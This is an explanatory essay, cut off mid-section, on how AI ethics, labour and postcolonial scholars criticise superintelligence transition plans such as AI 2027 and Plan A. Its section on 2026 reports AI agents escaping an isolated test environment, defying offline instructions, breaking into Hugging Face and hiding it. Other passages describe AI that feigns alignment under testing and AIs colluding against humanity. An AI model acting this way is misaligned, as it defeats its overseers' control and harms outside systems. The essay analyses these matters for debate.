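# Critiques of superintelligence transition plans from AI ethics, labor and postcolonial scholars

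## What are superintelligence transition plans, and who criticises them from outside the alignment community?

A superintelligence transition plan is a published proposal for how governments, companies or the world should get from today's AI to superintelligence without disaster, or hold it off. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Researchers, campaign groups and AI companies have written such plans since 2023, mostly out of fear that people could lose control of the systems, or that a few people could use them to control everyone else. AI ethics scholars, labor organisations and postcolonial scholars have criticised this way of thinking about AI. Broadly, they argue that it leaves out the people AI already harms and those whose work and data AI depends on.

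The plans followed two public appeals in 2023, which Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in a review of academic writing on AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco then gathered signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither appeal gave much detail on what should happen afterwards. By September 2026, AI companies were also discussing a slowdown. In *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), experts at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, assessed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

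### Alignment and the fear of losing control

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend for it. This is difficult because nobody writes the system's behavior by hand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an automated training process sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights, and that no engineer can adjust those weights to give the system a particular goal. A company can train the system on written rules, but its tests will show only that the system has followed them so far. A capable system with some other goal might have reason to behave well until the tests stop.

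The alignment community is made up of researchers and organisations mainly concerned with loss of control over advanced AI and other catastrophic risks from it. Much of their urgency comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. The speed of this loop depends heavily on compute, the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run AI, so several of the plans are largely about chips.

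### Four texts to check the criticism against

The best known of the four, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), is a forecast rather than a plan. Published in April 2025, it tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to do AI research. At first the systems make algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without them. A later model triples the pace. During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. *AI 2027* states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues added that 2027 had been their single most likely year, with median estimates somewhat later.

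Critics often treat the forecast *AI 2027* as a plan, perhaps because one of its endings is hopeful. But leaving out a policy for workers is a different kind of omission in a forecast than in a plan. *AI 2027* does include workers. In its scenario, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil in late 2026, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. In January 2027, OpenBrain pays billions of dollars for people to record themselves carrying out long tasks. Those people are data workers, the usual name for anyone paid to label, rate, write or moderate the material AI systems depend on. A critic can fairly ask whether the forecast gives them too small a part, and that is a question about its accuracy.

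The nonprofit behind the forecast, the AI Futures Project, then described the future it would like to see in *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published on 9 July 2026. In this scenario the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040; the project's launch post gives 2030 as the date without the deal. Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote parts of both scenarios, sets out the sequence in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones. They move the chips into licensed data centers that the other side's inspectors can enter. From the early 2030s companies train stronger systems under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate, and in the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts. They keep those systems in sealed,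 closely watched data centers and set them to work on alignment. Governments wait until the researchers are confident of the result before they hand over certain functions, such as the final say over nuclear weapons, and let development continue to superintelligence.

Two further provisions support the deal. AI companies publish their research methods, or, as co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios, "everything but the model weights". And if the agreement collapses, the data centers built under it are destroyed, so that a new race would not start with far more compute than the old one had. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect the deal to weaken over time, so they do not propose a longer delay. Arms treaties lapse, and by their calculation a secret project on the missing 1.5 percent of chips might produce something decisive in a little over a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also in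 time put dangerous training within reach of an ordinary laboratory.

Plan A also includes a citizen's dividend (a regular payment to every citizen from the wealth that AI produces) and terms on which other countries join. Both matter a good deal to the critics, as does the distinction between the deal, which the AI Futures Project recommends, and the events that follow it, which the project only predicts. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario. That figure is a forecast of what the deal would lead to, not a target. The project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

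*Plan A* favours its own proposal over four alternatives, which Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, summarises in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*: sabotage China's projects to buy time (Plan B), use up America's lead (Plan C), race (Plan D), or shut everything down (Plan S). According to Mowshowitz, *Plan A* expresses sympathy for the shutdown but doubt that it would win support or last.

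Scher and colleagues want to halt the dangerous part of AI development for as long as necessary, possibly decades. Their draft agreement of November 2025 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the alignment community. It would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no one could do another training run of that size, though people could keep using existing AI. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the arrangement. The parties would locate chips, monitor their use, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. They would enforce the agreement with sanctions and, as a last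 resort, by disrupting prohibited projects.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would prevent some beneficial AI from being built and create some new openings for authoritarian government. They list destabilised economies, mass surveillance and police-state oppression among the risks of AI, but write that humanity can probably survive these, whereas a takeover by misaligned systems would be irreversible. They add that a halt would also help with mass unemployment, so people who do not fear misalignment may support it for other reasons. Many of the critics would reject this ranking of risks, though some might still support a halt.

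The fourth text covers a wider range of problems but proposes far fewer detailed mechanisms. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They see alignment as only one of the "grand challenges" this would bring, along with new weapons, seizures of power by small groups, the moral standing of digital minds, and the question of who gets to claim resources in space. They want institutions to start preparing now because some decisions will come too early to leave to an aligned superintelligence, and whoever moves first may settle them for good. The paper is a counterexample to the criticism that planners care only about rogue machines.

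In April 2026, OpenAI published its own policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which deals more with workers and the public than with control of the technology. In *Plan A*, a post on further research published a day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) links to the paper as one of several rival proposals and complains that none is worked out in comparable depth.

### How ethics and safety became separate fields

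The groups that worry about harm from AI mostly attend different conferences because they have different origins.

Concern about machines smarter than people developed among philosophers, futurists and programmers, many of whom wrote for one another online. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000 under an earlier name, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience in 2014. Wealthy technology donors paid for much of the work. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The work still tends to appear as blog posts, preprints and company reports. Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that publications without peer review dominate the debate, and their own search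 suggests that the journal literature was small. Two large academic indexes returned 233 records in September 2024, and 81 remained after the reviewers removed duplicates and papers that mentioned existential risk only in passing.

The field of AI ethics studies discrimination, surveillance, labor conditions and concentrated power in the AI that companies and governments build and use. It took shape around studies of particular products. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, and reported that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classified faces by gender. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The field's main conference,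 on fairness, accountability and transparency, first met in 2018. Its funding came largely from universities, public research grants and general foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, which both backed the independent institute that Gebru founded in 2021 after a bitter departure from Google.

The separation was never complete, since AI companies have employed people from both fields. But because the fields had different funders and referees, neither side had much professional reason to read the other closely, which probably helps explain why so much of the criticism addresses talk of superintelligence in general. The appeals of 2023 made the two sides open rivals. Governments began to listen particularly to those warning of extinction. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated their warning in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis and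 colleagues note. People who had spent years documenting discrimination by existing systems now had to compete with that warning for regulators' attention.

### The critics and their evidence

AI ethics researchers mostly want to know how a given system affects the people it is used on. Their strongest evidence is the audit, a test that outsiders can repeat, along with court records, company documents and testimony from people whom a system has misjudged. By that standard, a story about 2040 looks weak whatever its content. Bareis and colleagues argue that no one can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are, and they recommend looking instead at how AI is embedded in society now. *AI 2027* would accept the first point. It draws on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it defends this method as armed forces defend war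 games, as unreliable but better than not thinking ahead. Some AI ethics scholars also study the planners themselves. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven linked ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of human-level AI.

Labour organisations and labour scholars ask who does the work, on what terms, and who decides when a machine replaces it. Trade unions answer to their members, draw their evidence from contracts, pay slips, strikes and interviews with workers, and give little weight to proposals that no one can enforce. In January 2023, *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than two dollars an hour for labelling violent and abusive text to make OpenAI's chatbot safer. That autumn, Hollywood's screenwriters ended a strike with a contract that limits how studios may use AI. Unions can cite that contract as proof that workers can bargain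 over a technology before it is fully in use, without a theory of superintelligence.

Postcolonial scholars study how empires still shape institutions and wealth after formal independence. Decolonial scholars also ask whose ideas of knowledge and progress survived. In writing on AI, the two overlap so much that their arguments can usually be treated together. A central idea is data colonialism, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's thesis that taking data from human life continues the colonial taking of land, labor and resources. The evidence comes from historical comparison and from tracing supply chains, from mines and labeling offices to the places where the profits end up. Others in this tradition challenge the notion of intelligence itself. Bareis and colleagues describe critics who consider the usual definition Western, mechanistic and unjust to other communities' understanding of the word.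 If they are right, the standard "outperforms the best human experts" already assumes one culture's ranking of abilities.

Some of these critics have worked in the AI industry. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac were at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when they wrote *Decolonial AI* with Marie-Therese Png in 2020. Some people also work across the groups. Gebru's institute, for example, has done as much to document data work as some unions have.

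### Three questions to put to a criticism

Few of these critics were answering the four texts. Bareis and colleagues, for example, ran their literature search on 27 September 2024, before any of the four texts existed. They reviewed 81 journal papers on existential risk and found that the papers had little to offer about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Extending that finding to Plan A would need separate support, since half of Plan A's story concerns where chips are located and who may inspect them.

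To check such a claim, a reader has to ask what the critic attributes to the plan, what the plan contains, and whether any relevant provision would meet the concern. The last question requires more than a keyword search, because authors can mention workers throughout a plan without offering them anything.

The answers sort criticisms into three kinds, for which some invented cases will do.

- **Gap:** something critics say is missing from a plan, and that is missing or too weak when a reader checks the text. A critic objects that a treaty on data centers gives no say to the towns that must host them. The treaty has forty articles on inspection and none on towns. If one article entitled the towns to a letter of notice, this would still be a gap.
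- **Misreading:** a criticism that credits a plan with a claim it does not make, or overlooks a provision it contains. A critic writes that a plan lets companies decide alone when to resume training, although its second chapter requires a vote in parliament.
- **Premise dispute:** a disagreement about facts or values that checking the plan's text cannot settle. A critic dismisses a plan because superintelligence is at least a century away, and its authors expect it within five years.

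Plan A is the hardest of the four to sort. Alexander explains that it deliberately assumes America makes only good choices, while every other country acts as it would in reality. A critic who objects that no American government is that wise has read the text correctly and is disputing whether a plan may start from that assumption, not pointing out a missing provision. Richard Ngo, himself part of the alignment community, helped critique drafts of Plan A and complained that readers cannot easily tell which parts are aims and which are there for realism. Mowshowitz reports that many people had the same trouble. Some misreadings of Plan A will therefore be partly due to its form.

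The omission of data workers also means more in a scenario with over a dozen supplements than in a short policy paper, which leaves most things out.

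## Do the plans rest on a false belief that superintelligence is coming?

Some critics reject the plans regardless of their provisions, because they do not believe that superintelligence is coming. Their objection tends to mix three claims. The strongest is that superintelligence is impossible, or that the word has no clear meaning. A weaker one is that people could build it but do not have to, so anyone who treats it as inevitable has already given up the most important decision, whether to build it. The third is that warnings about superintelligence help the companies building AI, whatever the people giving the warnings believe.

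Each claim needs its own evidence, and many people accept one while rejecting another. Borretti (2026) argues in *On Inevitability* that nothing makes superintelligence inevitable, but grants that in five years AI went from barely being able to write a sentence to committing cybercrime on its own.

### Bender and Hanna on *AI 2027*

The most direct attack on any of the four texts came from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the institute that Timnit Gebru founded. In *AGI*, an episode of their podcast recorded 18 days after *AI 2027* came out, they read long stretches of the scenario aloud and made fun of them (Bender and Hanna, 2025). Bender said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI that is supposed to precede superintelligence, is "not inevitable nor possibly even real".

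Their reason is that they see language models as what Bender calls "synthetic text extruding machines", which put out likely sequences of words that get any meaning from the reader. If that is right, a forecast in which the machines become programmers, then researchers, then superhuman researchers extrapolates from an ability they never had. *AI 2027* tries to avoid the question of whether models understand with a footnote inviting doubters to read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands". Bender does not accept this substitution, because people who know they are looking at synthetic text will treat it differently from people who take it at face value.

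*AI 2027* also asks critics to publish their disagreements so that others can judge years later who was right. Bender and Hanna refused to debate premises they found absurd, and said their purpose was ridicule. But several of their remarks were specific enough to check. Bender doubted that the models were close to real programming, which involves designing algorithms and testing as well as knowing a language's syntax. Hanna thought that the idea of AI doing science had nothing to do with how real science works. Hanna also asked where the scenario got its figure of 3 × 10²⁷ operations for the first big model (the estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵), when Microsoft and others seemed to be cutting back on data centers.

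Hanna, who studies protest, had a different complaint about the 10,000 people who march against AI in the scenario's Washington. That is a small crowd for the city, and in Hanna's view people protest about jobs and the economy, not about a technology. A listener searched the text for the word "union" and did not find it. Hanna was wrong about what people protest, because Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) includes a photograph of people marching against AI itself in San Francisco in July 2026. The missing unions are a real gap, though, because the scenario forecasts mass job losses and organised labor is one of the forces most likely to change the course of events.

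Bender and Hanna repeatedly call *AI 2027* Sinophobic. In the scenario, China "wakes up" in mid-2026, concentrates its computing in one zone and later steals an American model. Hanna likens this to anti-immigrant propaganda from the turn of the twentieth century. Some footnotes explain that the spies may be acting under coercion, which Bender takes as a sign that the authors knew how the passages looked. China is a rival and a thief in the chapters that Bender and Hanna read, but the scenario does not attribute the disaster to China. In the "race" ending, an American oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using a system that its own researchers distrust, and the American and Chinese AIs later make a deal with each other against everyone else. Whether it is reasonable to predict Chinese espionage is a premise dispute.

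Plan A appeared 15 months after the podcast. The same accusation is harder to make against it because China is an equal party to the deal, though critics could still object to its assumption that only America behaves ideally.

### What AI did in 2026

Many others share Bender and Hanna's view that language models only recombine words. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects versions of the idea from four left-leaning magazines. The Nation compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's. The New York Review of Books called chatbots plagiarists that rearrange fragments of earlier writing and "do not transcend them".

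That description became untenable in November 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. No earlier text contained this proof for a model to rearrange. If Claude understands nothing about prime numbers, as one can still hold, then proving the hypothesis did not require understanding. Hanna's view that AI has no bearing on real science is wrong at least for mathematics.

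The evidence from cybersecurity reflects less well on the companies. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Despite explicit instructions to stay offline, they worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, adds that Anthropic and Meta then admitted to similar escapes by their own models. By early December, American security agencies and eight companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, were urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, concludes that a fixed list of what AI will be able to do is a bad premise to work from.

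The British socialist writer Richard Seymour thinks it matters a great deal whether the agents wanted anything. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, that researchers who talk about its "goals" are describing a regular pattern in its output, and that the fear of AI depends on quietly treating that description as a cause. This may well be sound philosophy of mind. Bender's related distinction matters to someone reading medical advice from a chatbot, who ought to know that there is no person behind the words. But it was not much use to Hugging Face, because the agents acted together toward a result that their instructions ruled out, and the damage was the same whether or not they had an inner life.

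AI research is the most important capability for the plans because the intelligence explosion depends on it. The sceptics' doubts about this capability have held up better than their doubts about others. In November METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published a report on how AI is accelerating AI research, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, ranked among the week's three big stories. A week later Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote that we might have superintelligent AI researchers within a year if the trends continue, but added, "We also might not." When *AI 2027* described systems that completely automate AI research, Hanna objected that no such systems existed. They still don't, although the scenario doesn't place their arrival until the middle of 2027.

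Hanna's doubt about data centers now looks weakest. Bregman writes in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that four American companies will spend three times as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as the whole Marshall Plan cost. He complains that people who used to call AI a silly parrot now call the spending financial madness. They may be right about the spending, but a technology can work even when its investors lose money, as happened with railways.

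The prediction that language models could never produce new knowledge has failed, and so has the expectation that the build-out was already fading. Superintelligence itself remains unproven. In mathematics and hacking, success is clear and quick to check, but "virtually every task" includes a lot of work where nobody can check the answer for years. Still, a planner in late 2026 can take the possibility seriously without assuming anything far-fetched.

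### Normal technology and slow diffusion

More careful sceptics accept most of this. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published 12 days after *AI 2027* appeared. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. But they reject the view of AI as a separate and possibly superintelligent species.

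They also argue that intelligence is not well defined across species and cannot be measured on a single scale. They would rather talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and ask how technology has added to humanity's. The AI Futures Project, which quotes the essay at length in its reply, answers with a 2017 spoof in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues use the same kind of argument to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, so they conclude that "larger" is meaningless, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. The spoof is an effective reply to the claim that superintelligence has no meaning, and the usual definition requires only a task-by-task comparison with the best experts, not a single scale. But the spoof does not address the decolonial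 objection to the choice of tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than the best humans in many fields, because chance limits what anyone can do. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be exactly at human ability. It points out that an observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the limit of forecasting, and researchers have since found amateurs who do better. It concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example. The mathematical results of 2026 do not test either prediction, because proving a theorem doesn't depend on chance or persuasion.

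Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that AI will take time to change the economy, however capable it becomes. People have to build products from a new method, test them, learn to use them and reorganise their work, and each step takes time, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as reoffend or make an insurance claim, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years because each round of road testing could expand only as far as safety allowed, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself in hours. Although 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for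 between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, says AI's transformative effects will happen "over decades".

The AI Futures Project thinks this evidence comes from the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. It says there were still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but 76 percent of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking the hospital. Another study found that use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. More importantly, the scenario needs only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly excluded military AI from their essay, so to some extent the two sides are describing different parts of the world. Their real disagreement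 is over whether a system developed inside one company could overcome the obstacles outside it.

The achievements of 2026 leave that disagreement largely unchanged. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing had perhaps misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, nobody should abandon it because of the Riemann hypothesis. Very fast economic change would count against their view, but no economy has changed that fast yet. Plan A predicts real growth of 50 percent in 2032 and an average of 100 percent a year through 2037. *FP! Week In Review #41*, a newsletter whose author accepts that superintelligence could arrive sooner rather than later, rejects those numbers as absurd. Of the sceptics' predictions, slow diffusion has held up best, and it casts doubt on the plans'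 timetables for jobs and wealth.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will be adopted slowly does less to weaken the case for the plans' limits on training, because AI can do harm before it is adopted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had adopted them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly objects that a technology's effects can be gradual at first even if the technology is not normal.

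Narayanan and Kapoor have moved somewhat closer to their opponents. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and announce a research organisation that will study, among other things, the prospects of AI improving itself. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, and they want alignment to be one defence among many. Some critics think even this position concedes too much. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) rejects the word "normal" as well.

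### Do the plans treat superintelligence as inevitable?

Technological determinism is the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published in September 2025, Müller and Spielkamp find this belief throughout the debate on superintelligence. They argue that people treat the speculative assumption that superintelligence will exist as a fact to which every other policy must adjust, when they should treat it as one possible outcome that governments could promote or avoid. In their view, people then stop asking what kinds of AI they want and who should develop them, and ask only how to align superintelligence.

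They aim the charge at Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and at MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The charge seems fair against statements like Altman's, who has written that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build human-level AI. But the passage they quote from MacAskill and Moorhouse makes a conditional claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that the effective cognitive labor of AI models grows more than twentyfold every year, so business could go on as usual only if current trends "grind to a halt". Governments could halt the trends, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues describes how.

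Müller and Spielkamp also quote the "tempting plan" of aligning a superintelligence and letting it solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this plan largely to show its limits, since some problems will arrive before a superintelligence could help. The criticism is therefore partly a misreading, though a paper about how to prepare for superintelligence naturally draws attention away from whether to build it.

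In a footnote, Müller and Spielkamp list Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call to shut AI down as an example of pessimistic determinism. That is an odd use of the word. Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that disaster will follow if people build superintelligence, but he must also believe that they can stop, since he demands that they do.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, explains how superintelligence could come to seem inevitable even if it isn't. He calls this process "the manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. Since the middle of the last century, forecasters have promised human-level AI in a couple of decades, which is always soon enough to justify investment but far enough away to put off accountability. Journalists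 then present each improvement as a step toward the goal, young researchers go where the funding is, and governments hold back from regulating their national champions. Other kinds of AI go unfunded, which leaves fewer alternatives to the predicted future. The vocabulary also makes superintelligence seem inevitable, because calling alignment the central problem assumes that superhuman AI will exist.

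O'Sullivan's argument is stronger than Bender and Hanna's because it doesn't require superintelligence to be impossible. But O'Sullivan writes about Altman, Elon Musk, Anthropic, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and effective altruism, and doesn't name any transition plan. The argument has mixed results when applied to the four texts.

This criticism fails against Scher and colleagues, who want to stop anyone from building superintelligence for as long as necessary. O'Sullivan even suggests international limits on the most dangerous AI research, which is roughly what their treaty proposes. *AI 2027* allows that progress could be five times slower or faster than in its story, and Bender read that passage out on the podcast. But superintelligence arrives in both of its endings, so the scenario never shows a world that decides against building it.

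Plan A falls in between. It argues that two governments can choose to delay superintelligence by about ten years, so it does not treat the timing as fixed. It is closer to determinism about whether superintelligence will eventually be built, because it doubts that a permanent ban would win support or last. That premise is disputed and is now being tested in American politics. According to Phillips, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and direct the American government to seek treaties.

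### Who gains from the warnings?

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Such criticism repeats a technology's inflated claims and so helps to advertise it. Seymour's Jacobin essay applies the idea to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, and to Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company and put the risk above 10 percent within a decade. Seymour argues that a machine able to destroy humanity sounds worth a large share of the world's investment, and that the danger becomes a reason to build it before someone less careful does. The essay does not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying.

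The science writer Philip Ball goes further. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he describes the extinction story as one that the AI industry imposed. That description does not fit the history. O'Sullivan, also a critic of the story, traces it through mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s to a small group of futurists in the 1980s and 1990s, long before there was an AI industry to promote.

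Phillips answers from the left, in the same magazine as Seymour, a day later. Phillips finds the suspicion reasonable after the failed prophecies about overpopulation and the millennium bug, but argues that past false alarms don't show that this danger is unreal. Many of the people giving warnings have no AI to sell, including independent academics and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who is worried about the banking system. Bailey's concern falls well short of extinction, so it supports the claim that AI is a serious danger more than the claim that it could wipe out humanity.

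Neither Seymour nor Phillips considers what the plans would do to the AI companies. Scher and colleagues' treaty would forbid the companies from starting any large new training run, and Plan A would make them publish their methods and work under a ceiling set by two governments. These restrictions are hard to explain if the plans are advertising for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Limits on AI development can still benefit the companies that are ahead. The treaty lets people keep using existing AI, so the owners of the best models would not face stronger new competitors, and licensing data centers favors companies that can afford a license. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has published his own proposals for legislation to pace AI development. A critic has good reason to consider Anthropic's market position when reading them, just as unions read OpenAI's policy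 paper with its commercial interests in mind.

But a company's motive for giving a warning doesn't settle whether the warning is true. A company that sells flood insurance profits when people fear the river, so it makes sense to discount its warnings and check the river itself. If critics dismiss both an AI company's reassurances and its alarms as marketing, they can't use either to judge the danger, and they need other evidence, such as the logs of what the agents did at Hugging Face.

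Some writers on the left have grown impatient with the argument about hype. The LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* argues that employers use the threat of replacement to push workers into harder and less secure jobs, whether or not AI can do the work. That harm depends on exaggeration, but Blix's *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* argues that removing all the hype would solve hardly any problems, because most problems come from the political projects that AI serves.

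## Do plans for superintelligence draw attention and money away from present harms?

A critic can accept that superintelligence is possible and still object to planning for it, because news editors have limited space, funders have limited budgets, and lawmakers have time for only a few big laws on technology. When they give priority to plans for future systems, people harmed by today's systems, whether through wrong decisions, low pay or surveillance, get less coverage, less money and weaker protection than they otherwise would.

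The argument is that the plans displace present concerns, meaning that those concerns lose attention or money because of the plans. Critics often point to a concern that a plan doesn't mention and call this displacement. Reading the plan is enough to show the omission, but to show displacement a critic has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the plan.

### How the argument began

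In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its first footnote cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had warned about the dangers of ever larger language models. The four replied on 31 March through DAIR, Gebru's institute. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They wanted people to worry instead about the companies building these systems, which they accused of exploitative practices,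 centralising power and increasing inequality.

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. Three days later, the research institute Data & Society backed the statement in *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) and called for regulation based on people's rights instead of more self-regulation by the industry. Mitchell made the moral argument in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

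The letter did address some present concerns. In the text, which the philosophy site Daily Nous reprinted in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signatories ask whether we should automate away all the jobs and object to leaving such decisions to unelected tech leaders. They also urge policymakers to speed up AI governance. On its website, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that AI of any capability causes discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers. The critics had a stronger case against the main remedy, because a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have helped someone whom a weaker system had already rejected for a job.

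Others soon made the same argument, though not always about the same harms. That June a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial in order to dispute it. A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, but the near-term risks it listed were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, which are not what Gebru and Bender had in mind. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which describes the committee's warning, finds that neither side does justice to harms in the global South, and accuses the wealthy people who worry about extinction of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

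By December 2025, O'Sullivan had extended the complaint to governments. He argues that when we debate whether a future machine might eliminate humanity, we are not discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates, and that attention, resources and regulation shift toward the hypothetical case. He thinks this shift is deliberate and serves the companies.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the argument that talk about extinction distracts from present harms. For each supposed effect of that talk, such as more investment or more prominence for tech executives, it considers whether the talk caused the effect and whether the effect distracts anyone. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment, and may also explain the growing fear of extinction. The paper accepts that warnings could distract people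 if they are very abstract, deal only with systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly play down current harms, and that executives could distract people by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

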